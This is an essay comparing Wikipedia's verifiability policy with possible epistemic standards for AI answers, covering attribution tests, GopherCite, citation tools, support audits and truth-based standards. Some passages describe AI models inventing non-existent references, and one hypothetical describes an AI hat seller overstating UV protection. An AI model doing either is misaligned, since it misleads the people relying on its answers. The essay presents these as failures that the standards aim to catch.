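# Verifiability rather than truth as an epistemic standard for AI systems

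## What Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires and where it came from

Verifiability is one of the English Wikipedia's three core content policies. It allows an article to contain a statement only if other people can check that a reliable source has already published it. An editor's certainty that the statement is true does not count. The rule suits a project in which anyone may write, often under a pseudonym, and readers cannot tell which writers are experts. Readers of AI answers to factual questions have a similar problem, because the answers are fluent and readers cannot tell right ones from wrong ones by the prose alone. Whether Wikipedia's rule would also work for AI answers depends a good deal on what it requires, which is more in some respects and less in others than its reputation suggests.

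Wikipedia's verifiability rule can exclude true claims and admit false ones. *The convergence of notability and verifiability on Wikipedia*, an essay by someone who has edited the encyclopedia since 2003, gives the example of a biologist who discovers a new slime mold and wants to add it to Wikipedia. The essayist thinks she should write a paper first. Until she does, her true claim stays out. The essayist, who follows industrial music, has also come across newspaper concert notices that anyone who knew the band would find "hilariously wrong". Wikipedia generally treats mainstream newspapers as reliable sources, so an article can include such a false description.

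Wikipedia's verifiability policy lets editors agree to leave out material even when it has a good source. They may also decide that a concert notice is a poor source for a band's history, and if another reliable source disagrees with the notice, the article should report both accounts. The policy therefore gives editors several indirect ways to exclude or counter a known error, but it doesn't let them replace the error with their own unpublished correction, even if that correction is true.

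### What an editor has to show

In its April 2024 wording, the policy requires that all material be "attributable to reliable, published sources". "Attributable" is weaker than "attributed", and Wikipedia's no original research policy illustrates the difference with the sentence "the capital of France is Paris". That sentence needs no footnote, because nobody is likely to object to it and everyone knows that sources for it exist. A source must exist, but it can be in any language and need not be online. The article need not name it either, so an article with no references can comply.

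Editors must supply an inline citation, a reference attached to the particular passage, for every quotation, for contentious material about living or recently deceased people, and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Other claims only need to have a source somewhere, but if one person sincerely objects, an editor must cite that source.

"Published" here means available to the public in some form. This includes documents in an open archive, tombstones, paywalled books, and rare items that only one museum holds. Editors may not reject a source because it is expensive or hard to reach. "Others can check" therefore means that somebody could check the source with effort, even if the ordinary reader won't.

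Wikipedia's policy calls for reliable sources, meaning those with "a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy". Editors judge this by looking at the work, its creator, the publication it appeared in and the publisher. Personal websites, forum posts and social media mostly don't qualify, but there is an exception for established experts whom independent publishers have already published in the same field. Wikipedia and sites that copy it don't qualify either. Editors take disputes about a particular source to a public noticeboard.

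The source must also "directly support" the material, which the policy defines as the information being present explicitly in the source. A passage supports a statement if a reader would agree that, according to the passage, the statement is true. Whether the statement is factually correct is a separate matter, so the inaccurate concert notice fully supports the inaccurate description of the band.

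Whoever adds material, or restores it after a deletion, must show that it is verifiable. Other editors can remove a claim without proving it false. In a 2006 message reproduced in the policy's notes, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote that half-remembered information should be "removed, aggressively, unless it can be sourced". If the material is harmless, editors can instead add a "citation needed" tag and wait, or a "failed verification" tag if a source exists but does not support the text. Once an editor has offered a source in good faith, anyone who still wants the material removed must name a specific problem, such as an unreliable source, missing support or undue emphasis.

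Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources. The policy lists warning signs: an important claim that mainstream sources have not covered, a challenged claim that rests on self-published or self-interested sources, a reported remark that seems out of character for the speaker, and a claim that contradicts the prevailing view in a field. A footnote cites David Hume's maxim that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the idea that truth doesn't matter on Wikipedia, because an editor needs some estimate of how likely a claim is to call it exceptional. However, the policy bases that estimate mostly on mainstream sources and the views of relevant experts, rather than the editor's own hunch.

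### Original research, synthesis and neutrality

Wikipedia's no original research policy prohibits material for which no reliable published source exists. This includes new conclusions that an editor draws by combining sources, even if every part of the paragraph cites an accurate source.

The policy's example is a pair of sentences about the United Nations. Both give the organisation's stated objective, to maintain international peace and security, and the number of wars since its creation, 160. One joins the two facts with "but", which implies that the UN has failed. The other joins them with "and" and writes "only 160 wars", which implies that it has done rather well. An editor could cite sources for both facts, but not for either implied verdict. So the policy forbids editors to combine A from one source with B from another to reach C, unless a reliable source has already published that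 argument about that topic.

A second example, from a real article about two authors whom the policy calls Smith and Jones, is harder to accept. Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book. An editor wrote in the article that this did not meet the definition of plagiarism in a Harvard manual on the use of sources. The reasoning may well be sound, but it is still original research because no reliable source had applied the manual to the dispute. Wikipedia excludes some valid inferences so that its editors don't have to judge which ones are valid.

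Wikipedia lets editors go beyond the wording of a source when the step is roughly one that a stranger without special training could repeat. They may translate faithfully, summarise in their own words, and do routine calculations such as adding numbers, converting units or working out a person's age. Editors must agree that the result of a calculation is correct and meaningfully reflects the sources, and they may show their working in a footnote. They may not compare statistics from sources that used different methods. Similar limits apply to primary sources, the documents closest to an event. An editor may use a novel to describe its plot, because any educated person with the book could confirm the description, but an interpretation of the novel needs a secondary source that analyses it.

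Proving a claim is not enough to get it into Wikipedia. The policy quotes Wales as saying that a view held by only a tiny minority does not belong there, except perhaps in some side article, "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not". Verifiability is therefore narrower than a general respect for evidence, because only publication counts as evidence.

The third core policy, the neutral point of view, applies when reliable sources disagree. Editors must represent all the significant views those sources have published, roughly in proportion to their prominence, and must say who holds which view in a dispute. Once a claim qualifies for inclusion under the verifiability policy, the neutrality policy determines how much space it gets and whether the article states it as fact or attributes it to someone.

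In *The Truth of Wikipedia*, Tkacz (2012) gives the example that an article cannot assert "Jesus was resurrected", which is contested, but can flatly assert "Most Christians believe in the resurrection of Jesus", which is not. Tkacz argues that editors who do this have redirected the question of truth. They must still establish that most Christians do believe this, that the source is reliable and that it supports the sentence. Tkacz therefore disagrees with both the admirers and the critics of Wikipedia who had described this sort of move as abandoning truth.

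This seems right, and it matters for any attempt to borrow the rule. Verifiability still requires plenty of factual judgement, but much of it becomes judgement about documents. Two people who distrust each other can at least look at the same page, though they may still disagree about what it means.

### From crank physics to a slogan

Neutrality is the oldest of the three policies. Nupedia, the encyclopedia project that preceded Wikipedia, had a "Lack of Bias" policy in 2000, and Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales, recalled it as one of the first things they agreed on. Tkacz traces Wikipedia's own neutrality page to 2001. Citation came later. According to *The convergence of notability and verifiability on Wikipedia*, early contributors treated Wikipedia as a place to draft articles for Nupedia, which would check the facts before an article counted as finished. They mostly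 brought up sources when someone asked for them on an article's discussion page.

The essayist recalls that this arrangement came under pressure when prolific writers of home-made physics theories discovered Wikipedia, and physicists among the editors responded by requiring that a theory have at least some mention in the physics literature. This is a personal recollection, and the essayist invites correction from anyone who has searched the archives, but a message from the time fits it well. On 12 July 2003 a contributor to Wikipedia's English mailing list raised three physics articles, "Plasma cosmology", "Dynamic theory of gravity" and "Rotating magnetic field". Jimmy Wales, in *Crackpot articles* (2003), replied that he knew too little physics to comment on the particulars. If the concepts were valid, he wrote, editors should repair the articles. If they were well-known crackpot ideas,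 Wikipedia should have articles that identified them as ideas the leading scientists reject. If one anonymous crank had invented them, editors should eventually delete the articles, "not for being false, but for failing the test of confirmability".

The reply shows the rule's purpose better than the later slogan does. Wales could not judge the physics, and this test meant he did not have to. Someone without a physics degree can check in a library whether physicists have written about a theory. The second case also shows that a theory was never excluded just for being false. If many people discuss a false theory, it gets an article, which reports that experts reject it.

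Around 2004 and 2005, newspapers noticed that people were using Wikipedia as a reference work and began to ask why anyone should believe it. Sanger joined the critics and called for more deference to experts. The essayist recalls that many editors dismissed parts of this criticism but accepted that Wikipedia should document its sources. By about 2006, Wikipedia had a strong culture of citation.

Editors soon found that the rule could justify keeping articles as well as deleting them. The essayist had translated an entry on a minor Prussian official from an old German biographical dictionary, and somebody proposed deleting it on the grounds that the man had done nothing of interest. Its defenders won by arguing that a major reference work had covered him and that readers could check the facts there. For historical figures, editors largely stopped asking whether a person mattered, a question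 they had never answered consistently, and asked instead whether a reliable source had written about the person.

By September 2008, the policy also had its slogan, and opened with "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". A historian's blog post, History News Network's *Wikipedia's epistemological methods* (2008), explained the slogan to puzzled colleagues and offered two readings of it: a postmodern doubt about truth, or a practical concession to the way Wikipedia's community works. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, a blog post from the years when the slogan was still in force, preserves the explanation that followed it in the policy. What counted was whether readers could check that a reliable source had published the material, not whether editors thought *unsourced* material was true. Read with that explanation, the slogan is aimed only at editors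 who want to add something without a source because they know it to be true, although on its own it sounds like permission to publish falsehoods.

Editors fought over that difference from 2010 to 2012. Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc* (2011) preserves some of their comments from an October 2011 vote on revising the passage. One supporter of the change called the phrase "the single most idiotic thing about Wikipedia" and wanted the threshold to be both verifiability and veracity. Wikipedia's *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by editors, also calls for both. Another supporter complained that the wording fed endless legalistic quarrels on discussion pages and said that changing it would end them.

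Defenders of the slogan compared it to the rules of evidence in court, where a judge can exclude testimony and still care about the truth. The blog The Wikipedian quotes this comparison in a reply to the podcaster John Siracusa, who had argued that an encyclopedia with truth as its final goal could remove a claim that was verifiable but demonstrably wrong. The blogger answered that people would then argue about what had been demonstrated, with no basis for settling the argument, and that verifiability is at least achievable. This reply is strong when editors disagree about the facts but weaker when everyone involved can see that the source is wrong, and Siracusa's complaint was partly about such cases.

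In 2012 editors removed the slogan from the policy's opening. It survives in a note that the page "previously expressed" the principle in those words, with a pointer to an essay about them. The requirement hardly changed. In an undated later version, with the slogan already in the note, even something editors were sure was true "must be verifiable before you can add it". The April 2024 version replaces "verifiable" with a concrete condition, that a reliable source must have published the material first. The main change since the dispute was that readers of the first paragraph would no longer conclude that Wikipedia had no interest in truth.

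*Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Sáez Trumper, 2026) still lists verifiability among Wikipedia's core content policies, but adds that articles frequently fail to meet it. Wikipedia received about six edits a second in 2024, too many for volunteers to tag every uncited claim promptly. The paper presents an open-source model that estimates where references are missing. Wikipedia itself therefore only partly meets the standard that AI systems might borrow. ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* reports that editors voted 40 to 2 in 2026 for a policy that keeps language models from adding content of their own.

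### Where a language model's statements come from

When someone challenges a statement, a human editor can go and find the book that supports it. Whether a language model can produce a comparable source depends on how it arrived at the statement.

One route is parametric knowledge, meaning what the model can state from its training alone. During training, software feeds the model a vast quantity of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The model doesn't keep the documents. A fact that appeared on thousands of pages affects many parameters, and nothing in them records which pages it came from. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model uses its parameters to compute how probable each possible next fragment is, given the question. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process.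 The resulting answer, "Paris", is correct, but the model consulted no document to produce it.

If the user then asks for a citation, the same process generates it. The title of a famous paper may come out right because it appeared often in the training text, while the title of an obscure one may be a blend of plausible parts. Notabilias' *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026), a company blog post on Wikipedia and AI, gives the example of a list of eleven references in flawless house style, three of which did not exist. The post attributes this to the model predicting what a citation in that position would look like. That explanation is fair for a model working alone, but the post applies it to language models in general, and many AI products now search before they answer.

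The other route is searching, commonly called retrieval. The system turns the question into one or more queries, fetches documents, usually from the web, and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model still predicts one fragment after another, but it now uses the retrieved passages to do so. Because the software has the address of each page it fetched, the system can show a source. A deep research agent runs many such searches and writes a long report with citations.

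Most ordinary parametric statements, such as the one about Paris, are verifiable in Wikipedia's sense because a reliable source for them exists somewhere, even though the model has no record of it to give the reader. A system could also find a source afterwards and attach it. That would satisfy Wikipedia's policy, which doesn't require editors to have learned a fact from the source they cite. The Harvard manual in the Smith and Jones affair was stricter and required writers to cite the source they had consulted. The equivalent for AI systems is a faithful citation, meaning a citation to a document the system relied on when it produced the statement. Retrieval makes faithful citation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the model still uses its parameters as it writes, and a sentence may come entirely from them rather than from the linked page.

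There are three positions on what to demand of AI systems. The sourcing standard extends Wikipedia's rule to them, so a system should assert only what it can attribute to an identified, reliable source. Under the truth standard, people should judge a system's statements by whether they are true, with or without a source. Under the checkable-argument standard, a claim is acceptable if its grounds, which may be a source, a calculation, a proof or a body of data, are laid out so that others can check them. Suppose an AI system sorting microscope images picks out the undescribed slime mold before any biologist does. The system should not assert the discovery under the sourcing standard. The assertion is good under the truth standard if the mold really is new, and under the checkable-argument standard if the system supplies the images and comparisons that a specialist would need to repeat the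 identification.

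## The case for requiring AI answers to cite sources

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023), in *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, argue that people expect students, journalists and scholars to name their sources, and should expect the same of language models. They would not require citations for translations or summaries, whose source is the text the user supplied, or for statements of opinion. Citations matter when a system states something as fact and the reader cannot see where it came from, as is usually the case when someone asks a chatbot a factual question.

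Shaier and colleagues would ideally like a model to point to the part of its training data that supports a statement, whereas today's products mostly search for documents. Like Wikipedia, the researchers would also accept a source that played no part in producing the answer, as long as a person can use it to check the answer.

### Four arguments for the standard

People who disagree about a fact can often still agree about what is written on a page. The Wikipedian's defence of Wikipedia's rule relied on this. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, gives a recent example from teaching in *Sources and Verifiability in the Age of AI*. His students write Wikipedia articles, and a detector flags passages that look AI-generated. The detector is sometimes wrong, and accusing a student could start a long and hostile argument, so Wunsch checks the cited source instead. Almost all the flagged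 passages fail this check, usually because the information isn't on the cited page. This is one teacher's experience, but it shows how people can check a document instead of arguing over a question that neither side can settle.

A source also gives readers an alternative to taking an answer on trust. Wikipedia's *Verifiability, not truth*, an essay by editors about the old slogan, tells readers "We don't ask for their blind trust". Someone who gets an unsourced answer from an AI system must either believe it or research the question from scratch, but with a citation they can check one passage. Even if only a few readers check, they can warn the rest. However, Shaier and colleagues point out that people tend to trust a text more if it has citations, even when they haven't opened them, so citations could increase blind trust if nobody checks them.

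Sources also help people trace and correct errors. Suppose an AI answer gives George Washington's birth year as 1722 instead of 1732. Without a source, a reader who notices the mistake can't tell how it arose. If the answer links to a page that gives 1732, the system misread the page, and its developers need to fix the system. If the page gives 1722, the source is wrong, and the developers can look for other answers that relied on it. Wikipedia's essay uses the same date to distinguish a tour guide's slip, which editors should ignore, from a real dispute, such as a historian arguing that new evidence supports 1722. It also notes that some sources give Washington's birthday as 11 February and others as 22 February, and that both are right because they use different calendars. Without sources, two AI answers that gave these different dates would look contradictory.

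Finally, a system that has to find a source has a reason to abstain when it can't find one. A model that answers from its parameters alone can always produce something, whether or not it learned the fact in training. Developers can train models to admit ignorance, but a failed search is a separate signal that ordinary software can detect. This signal should work best against invented details, such as a court case that never took place, because no page will match them.

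A failed search can also mislead. When Wunsch asked ChatGPT for research on Michelangelo's sculpture *Dying Slave*, it produced a good bibliography of mostly real sources, but then cited websites rather than the major books. Its stated reason was that most of those books are not fully readable online. Wikipedia accepts books available only in libraries, but a search-based system might abstain on a question that such a book answers. Popular falsehoods create the opposite problem, because somebody has usually published a page that supports them. The abstention argument therefore depends on how good the system's collection of sources is and whether the system can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

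### How far the comparison with a court carries

The editors' essay compares Wikipedia's rule to a court's rules of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that Anglo-American law has many special rules about what evidence the parties may introduce, how they must present it and how the court may use it. A judge may exclude a second-hand report even if it is accurate, partly because the other side can't question the person who made it. Such a rule excludes some truths, but its defenders hope it prevents more errors than it causes.

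The comparison is fair up to this point, but a court applies these rules to prepare for a decision about what happened. After the judge admits the evidence, a judge or jury weighs it and finds the facts. Wikipedia has no such stage. Its editors, according to Wikipedia's essay, are "not truth-finders" and only report that someone else claims to have found the truth. The reader of an AI answer has to act as the jury, but normally hears from only one side. In a trial, opponents introduce competing evidence and cross-examine each other's witnesses, whereas an AI system chooses the documents, picks the passages to show and draws the conclusion.

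Courts and Wikipedia also prefer nearly opposite kinds of evidence. Common-law courts generally prefer testimony from people who saw the event and are wary of hearsay. Wikipedia prefers published accounts, ideally by people who have analysed the event from some distance, and excludes unpublished eyewitness accounts. The essay gives the example of Louis Pasteur, who refuted spontaneous generation, the theory that living things regularly arise from lifeless matter. If Wikipedia had existed before Pasteur's work, it would have presented the theory as accepted. It would also have rejected a correction from Pasteur until other scientists had reviewed his findings and he had published them, whereas a court could have called him as an expert witness.

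The comparison answers the charge that Wikipedia doesn't care about truth, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia's particular exclusions make its articles more accurate, let alone that the same exclusions would make AI answers more accurate.

### Attributable to Identified Sources

People who grade AI answers need a more exact definition of support than Wikipedia's policy provides. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research, 2021) gives one, called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. In its main example, a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was, and the system replies that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25.

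Nobody can check the second reply on its own, because it doesn't identify "he". Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" can't be checked without knowing when. The grader has to work out what the reply means in context: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Rashkin and colleagues call this a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret without the earlier conversation, knowing only when the system produced it. Linguists call the rewritten sentence the explicature of the original.

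Let s be the system's sentence, c its context (the preceding conversation plus the time t), E(c, s) the explicature, and P the passage or passages that the system cites. The sentence s is AIS if it meets four conditions:

1. The system provides P along with s.
2. A reader can interpret s in its context, so that E(c, s) exists.
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition and not, for example, a question.
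4. A generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, E(c, s)" is correct at time t.

In the example, P is a paragraph from Wikipedia that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and dates the album to November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the time, but 1968 minus 1943 is 25 and his birthday had passed by November, so a hearer would accept "According to this paragraph, George Harrison was 25 years old when the album came out". Like Wikipedia, the definition allows simple arithmetic. The time t matters for a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". The paragraph dates his death to November 2001, so the sentence passes in December 2021 but would have failed in 2010.

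Other cases depend on what the hearer already knows. Suppose a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions.

None of the four conditions requires P to be correct. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out factuality, treating the source as the reference and leaving its quality to separate measurements. If the paragraph wrongly gave Harrison's birth year as 1934, the answer "34 years old" would pass the test and the correct answer would fail. AIS therefore shares Wikipedia's requirement that a source support the claim, but not its requirement that the source be reliable. It is stricter than Wikipedia in requiring the system to actually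 supply the source.

Because the test leaves out factuality, graders don't need to know anything about the subject of an answer. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, none with a background in linguistics, to apply it. The annotators first saw an answer without its source and judged whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the answer. Even a slightly altered detail counted as a failure. Five annotators rated each example, and pairs of annotators agreed on the support question 88 to 92% of the time, depending on the task.

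The test also distinguished between systems that should score differently. Annotators found 88% of a small model's understandable answers fully supported when it could see the relevant document, compared with 25% for a version that answered without seeing it.

Agreement was lower when Rashkin and colleagues compared the annotators with two of the researchers, who had rated 50 examples from each of two tasks and settled their differences by discussion. Individual annotators matched the researchers' ratings of support 78% of the time for conversational answers and 86% for news summaries, and tended to be more lenient. Most of the disagreements over conversational answers arose when the answer and document named a person differently, for instance when only one used a first name. These results suggest that strangers can usually agree on support after some training. The annotators didn't judge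 whether the answers were true, so the study doesn't measure how much easier it is to agree on support than on truth.

### GopherCite and quotations that software enforces

Developers can also use judgements like these to train a system. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system called GopherCite this way (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). GopherCite is old by the field's standards, but its design makes the parts of a citing system easy to see.

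GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and collects the top results. A language model with 280 billion parameters then writes many candidate answers, each using one of the retrieved pages. Each candidate consists of a claim, the page's title and a quotation from the page. As the model writes the quotation, the software only lets it choose text that matches the page exactly, so the model can't invent a quotation, although it can choose an irrelevant or misleading one.

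The model writes the claim before the quotation. In terms of probabilities,

Pr(claim, quotation | question, pages) = Pr(claim | question, pages) × Pr(quotation | claim, question, pages).

The model receives the page as input at both steps, but it may still draw the claim from its parameters and add a suitable quotation afterwards. GopherCite is meant to give quotations that support its claims, but Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to guarantee that the quotation was the reason for the claim.

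Human raters compared pairs of answers, chose the one they preferred, and judged whether each answer was plausible and supported. A plausible answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. A supported answer came with a quotation that was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. DeepMind used 33,242 rated pairs to train a smaller model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements. GopherCite could then write up to 64 candidate answers and show the user the one with the highest predicted score. In another version, DeepMind also trained the main model to produce answers that the reward model would score highly.

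Raters judged the answers from GopherCite's best version both plausible and supported on 80% of 115 short factual questions, with a 90% confidence interval of about six percentage points either way. Answers and evidence that people had selected for the same questions scored 83.5%. The best version used a reward model to choose among 64 answers. When it wrote only one answer, it scored about 50%, so much of the improvement came from selecting answers with the reward model. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the best version scored 67%.

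GopherCite could also abstain, replying "I don't know" if its best candidate answer scored below a set threshold. Declining about a third of the questions raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 80% to 90% on the factual questions, and from 67% to 80% on the requests for explanations.

This is encouraging, but the sourcing argument describes a system that abstains because a search has failed, whereas GopherCite declined because the reward model predicted that raters would judge the answer or its quotation poorly. The reward model's score was a better guide to when to abstain than the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. But DeepMind had trained the reward model on raters' verdicts, which would have helped even without quotations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quotation contributed.

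Menick and colleagues also describe true claims that a short quotation can't easily support. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", for example, a system might have to list every president's occupation. A quotation can also be accurate but selective, such as one from a study whose results several others failed to reproduce. Even GopherCite's well-supported answers were not reliably true, as its poor results on a set of trick questions showed.

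### What current systems attach to an answer

Current systems still use software to control what a model can cite, but they differ in how precisely they identify the evidence. Anthropic's *Citations*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a feature that works with documents the developer supplies. Software divides ordinary text documents into sentences. The model marks the sentences that support each claim, and the software returns their exact text and location, such as a page number or a range of characters. If a document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks about both colours, the system can cite the first sentence for its claim about grass and the second for its claim about the sky.

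Anthropic also tells developers that the feature won't cite documents or locations they didn't provide. This prevents the invented references that a model can produce without it. It doesn't ensure that the cited passage supports the claim, or that every claim has a citation. In its instructions for extracting data from documents, Anthropic advises developers to check that each value has at least one citation, because the service doesn't guarantee it.

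Web search usually produces less precise citations. With Google's search tool, a Gemini model decides whether a search would help and uses the results in its answer. The software then links each part of the answer to a web address. In Google's example, the sentence about Spain's 2–1 win over England in the Euro 2024 final links to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence, about Spain's record fourth title, links to UEFA, the European football association. Each link is attached to a specific sentence, but readers have to find the supporting passage on the page themselves. OpenAI's web search also adds links by default, and the company requires developers to make them clearly visible and clickable.

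OpenAI's advice on instructing a model to cite sources resembles a short version of Wikipedia's rules. OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model should cite a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines, and recommends blocks for most purposes. Line ranges are more precise but harder for the model to get right. Under the suggested instructions, the model should cite only sources that "directly support" the text, the same words Wikipedia's policy uses. It should also never invent a source identifier, and should describe any disagreement between sources accurately. Developers can add a rule that more than half the citations should come from widely recognised authorities. Software can easily check whether an identifier exists, but these instructions alone don't guarantee that the model will correctly judge whether a source supports the text or is authoritative.

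Developers can also check automatically whether sources support an answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with a set of texts and returns a score from 0 to 1 in less than half a second. A sentence counts as grounded only if all of it follows from the texts. Given two passages about the film *Titanic*, the service finds support for the statement that James Cameron directed it, but none for "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", although Winslet did star in it.

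Google Cloud's service can also take account of who wrote a text. If a text labelled as Wikipedia's names Toronto as the capital of Ontario, the service accepts the claim that Wikipedia names Toronto as the capital, but rates a claim that the Ontario government does so as less well supported. This is close to an automatic version of the "According to P, s" test. Google Cloud calls the supplied texts "facts", but the service doesn't check whether they are true.

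Companies have also recently made sources more prominent in consumer products. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* that Google moved links higher in its search engine's AI-written answers in October 2026. In its announcement, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026), Google also promised more context about sources. Endicott (2026) reports in *Copilot in Word finally shows where its answers come from* that Microsoft has added citations to the Copilot assistant in Word. Features like these make attribution easier, but a system that followed the sourcing standard would also withhold any factual claim for which it had no reliable source.

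### A cheap audit of support

Citations also allow an outsider to estimate how often a system's claims lack support. Suppose an auditor picks 100 factual claims at random from a month of a system's answers and opens the source given for each. The auditor finds 8 claims unsupported, counting any claim without a source as a failure. The best estimate of the failure rate is 8%, but a different sample would probably give a somewhat different figure. One standard way to get a 95% interval is to keep every possible true rate p that satisfies

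|0.08 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100).

At p = 0.15, both sides are about 0.07, so the upper limit is about 15%. The same calculation gives a lower limit of about 4%, so the auditor can report a rate of roughly 4 to 15%. As long as the sample is random, the interval is much the same whether the system made ten thousand claims that month or ten million. With 32 failures among 400 claims, the interval would narrow to about 6 to 11%.

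Checking citations is fairly quick. By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' study, annotators took an average of 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer. At that speed, one person could check 100 claims in about two hours, and having five people check every claim would take about ten hours of work in total. Longer sources would take more time, and the annotators needed about 264 seconds for each news summary. Links to a whole page rather than a passage would also take longer to check.

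The interval accounts for chance variation in which claims were sampled, but not for mistakes by the raters. Two raters who agree 89% of the time will disagree on about 11 claims in every 100, more than the 8 failures in the example. An auditor would need several raters per claim and some way to settle disagreements, and should publish the disputed cases. Because the claims and sources are available, a company that disputes the result can check the same passages.

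An auditor could apply the same formula to false claims, but counting them would take much more work. The rater could no longer stop after reading one passage, and might need to search widely, understand the subject and decide between conflicting sources. For some claims, nobody knows the answer yet. If the rater only looks the claim up in a better source, the audit again measures support, this time from a source the rater chose. Some claims, such as sums, are exceptions because anyone can check them directly. When Menick and colleagues had raters judge whether GopherCite's answers were true, they supplied correct and incorrect answers from an existing set of test questions so the raters would not have to do outside research. No such answer key exists for a random sample of real users' questions to an AI system.

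## The case for judging AI answers by their truth

People usually ask factual questions because they want true answers, even though auditors can check an answer's support more easily than its truth. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together gains little from a wrong answer, however well it is cited. Supporters of the truth standard therefore see sources as one way to get true answers, worth keeping where they help.

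### Counting true beliefs

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out a general version of this view in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). He proposed judging a social practice, such as a court procedure or a newspaper's editing rules, by how well it leads people to true beliefs on questions that interest them. In his simplest scoring scheme, a person gets 1 for believing the true answer to a question, 0.5 for having no opinion and 0 for rejecting the true answer. A good practice tends to raise these scores.

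If a true belief scores 1, no opinion 0.5 and a false belief 0, a strict demand for sources might lower a group's total score. Suppose 100 people with no prior opinion each ask an AI system a different question and believe whatever it tells them. A cautious system finds sources for 60 answers, all true, and abstains on the rest, so the group scores 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80. A less strict system gives the same 60 answers and 30 more true ones, but gets 5 wrong and abstains on 5, so the group scores 90 + 5 × 0.5 = 92.5.

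The cautious system is more reliable, but the freer one leaves people better informed overall, assuming a false belief does only as much harm as a true belief does good. The result would reverse if a false belief did more than six times as much harm, which seems plausible for questions about medicines.

Don Fallis, a philosopher and information scientist, applied Goldman's approach in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (2008) and concluded that Wikipedia probably has quite good effects on what people believe. Studies had found it about as reliable as traditional encyclopedias, and it looked better still next to the free websites people would otherwise read. Fallis also credited it with answering many questions, answering them quickly and reaching many people, and he thought these strengths could outweigh some loss of reliability.

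The choice of comparison matters for AI too, because a person who gets no answer from a chatbot may turn to a forum post rather than an expert. This approach is compatible with Wikipedia's rule, which would be preferable by Goldman's test wherever it produced more true beliefs than the alternatives.

### Falsehoods that a system should have avoided

An AI system could tell millions of people different falsehoods, each chosen to persuade its listener. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) looked for a standard that would prevent this. They rejected harm as the test because evaluators would have to trace events long after the conversation, and some victims never discover that a system misled them.

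They also considered honesty, which they distinguish from truthfulness as follows. For every statement S:

- a system is *honest* if it states S only when it believes S;
- a system is *undeluded* if it believes S only when S is true;
- a system is *truthful* if it states S only when S is true.

An honest AI system with accurate beliefs is truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating some convenient falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood. To judge honesty, evaluators would also need to know what a system believes, and Evans and colleagues doubted that they could find this out for every kind of system. To judge truthfulness, evaluators only need to compare the system's statements with the world.

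No system can avoid every falsehood, and nobody knows what all the falsehoods are. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such at the time.

This standard excuses some errors. A system isn't negligent if it had good reason to trust a source that turned out to be wrong. A system that repeated a newspaper's mistaken concert notice would probably meet the standard, just as a Wikipedia editor would meet Wikipedia's. But if the system could tell the notice was wrong and repeated it anyway, it would be negligent, whereas a Wikipedia editor would still need a published correction.

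### How evaluators would recognise one

Evaluators would first decide whether the statement was too likely to be false, using everything they know, including facts that came to light after the statement was made. They would then decide whether an AI system should have noticed this, given the information it could reasonably have had.

Evans and colleagues give the example of an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems would describe the same hats more accurately or admit that they didn't know. Evaluators compare the seller with other systems rather than with its own abilities, because otherwise a company could escape blame by using a weak system.

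This comparison breaks down if every system in a trade has the same reason to exaggerate. As an alternative, evaluators could give each statement an accuracy score g(S) between 0 and 1, and a benchmark group of AI systems could estimate the same score, b(S). For a threshold τ, the statement is negligent if

g(S) < τ and b(S) < τ.

Suppose τ is 0.5 and the evaluators give the hat claim 0.1. If the benchmark systems give it 0.3, the claim is negligent. If they give it 0.8, it is probably false but excusable, because good contemporary systems would have made the same mistake. The standard would become stricter as the benchmark systems improved or the evaluators raised τ.

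Ambiguous statements need another step. "Everest is the biggest mountain" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means greatest in volume. Evans and colleagues suggest weighting the truth value of each reading by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If nine listeners in ten would take "biggest" to mean "tallest", the statement scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

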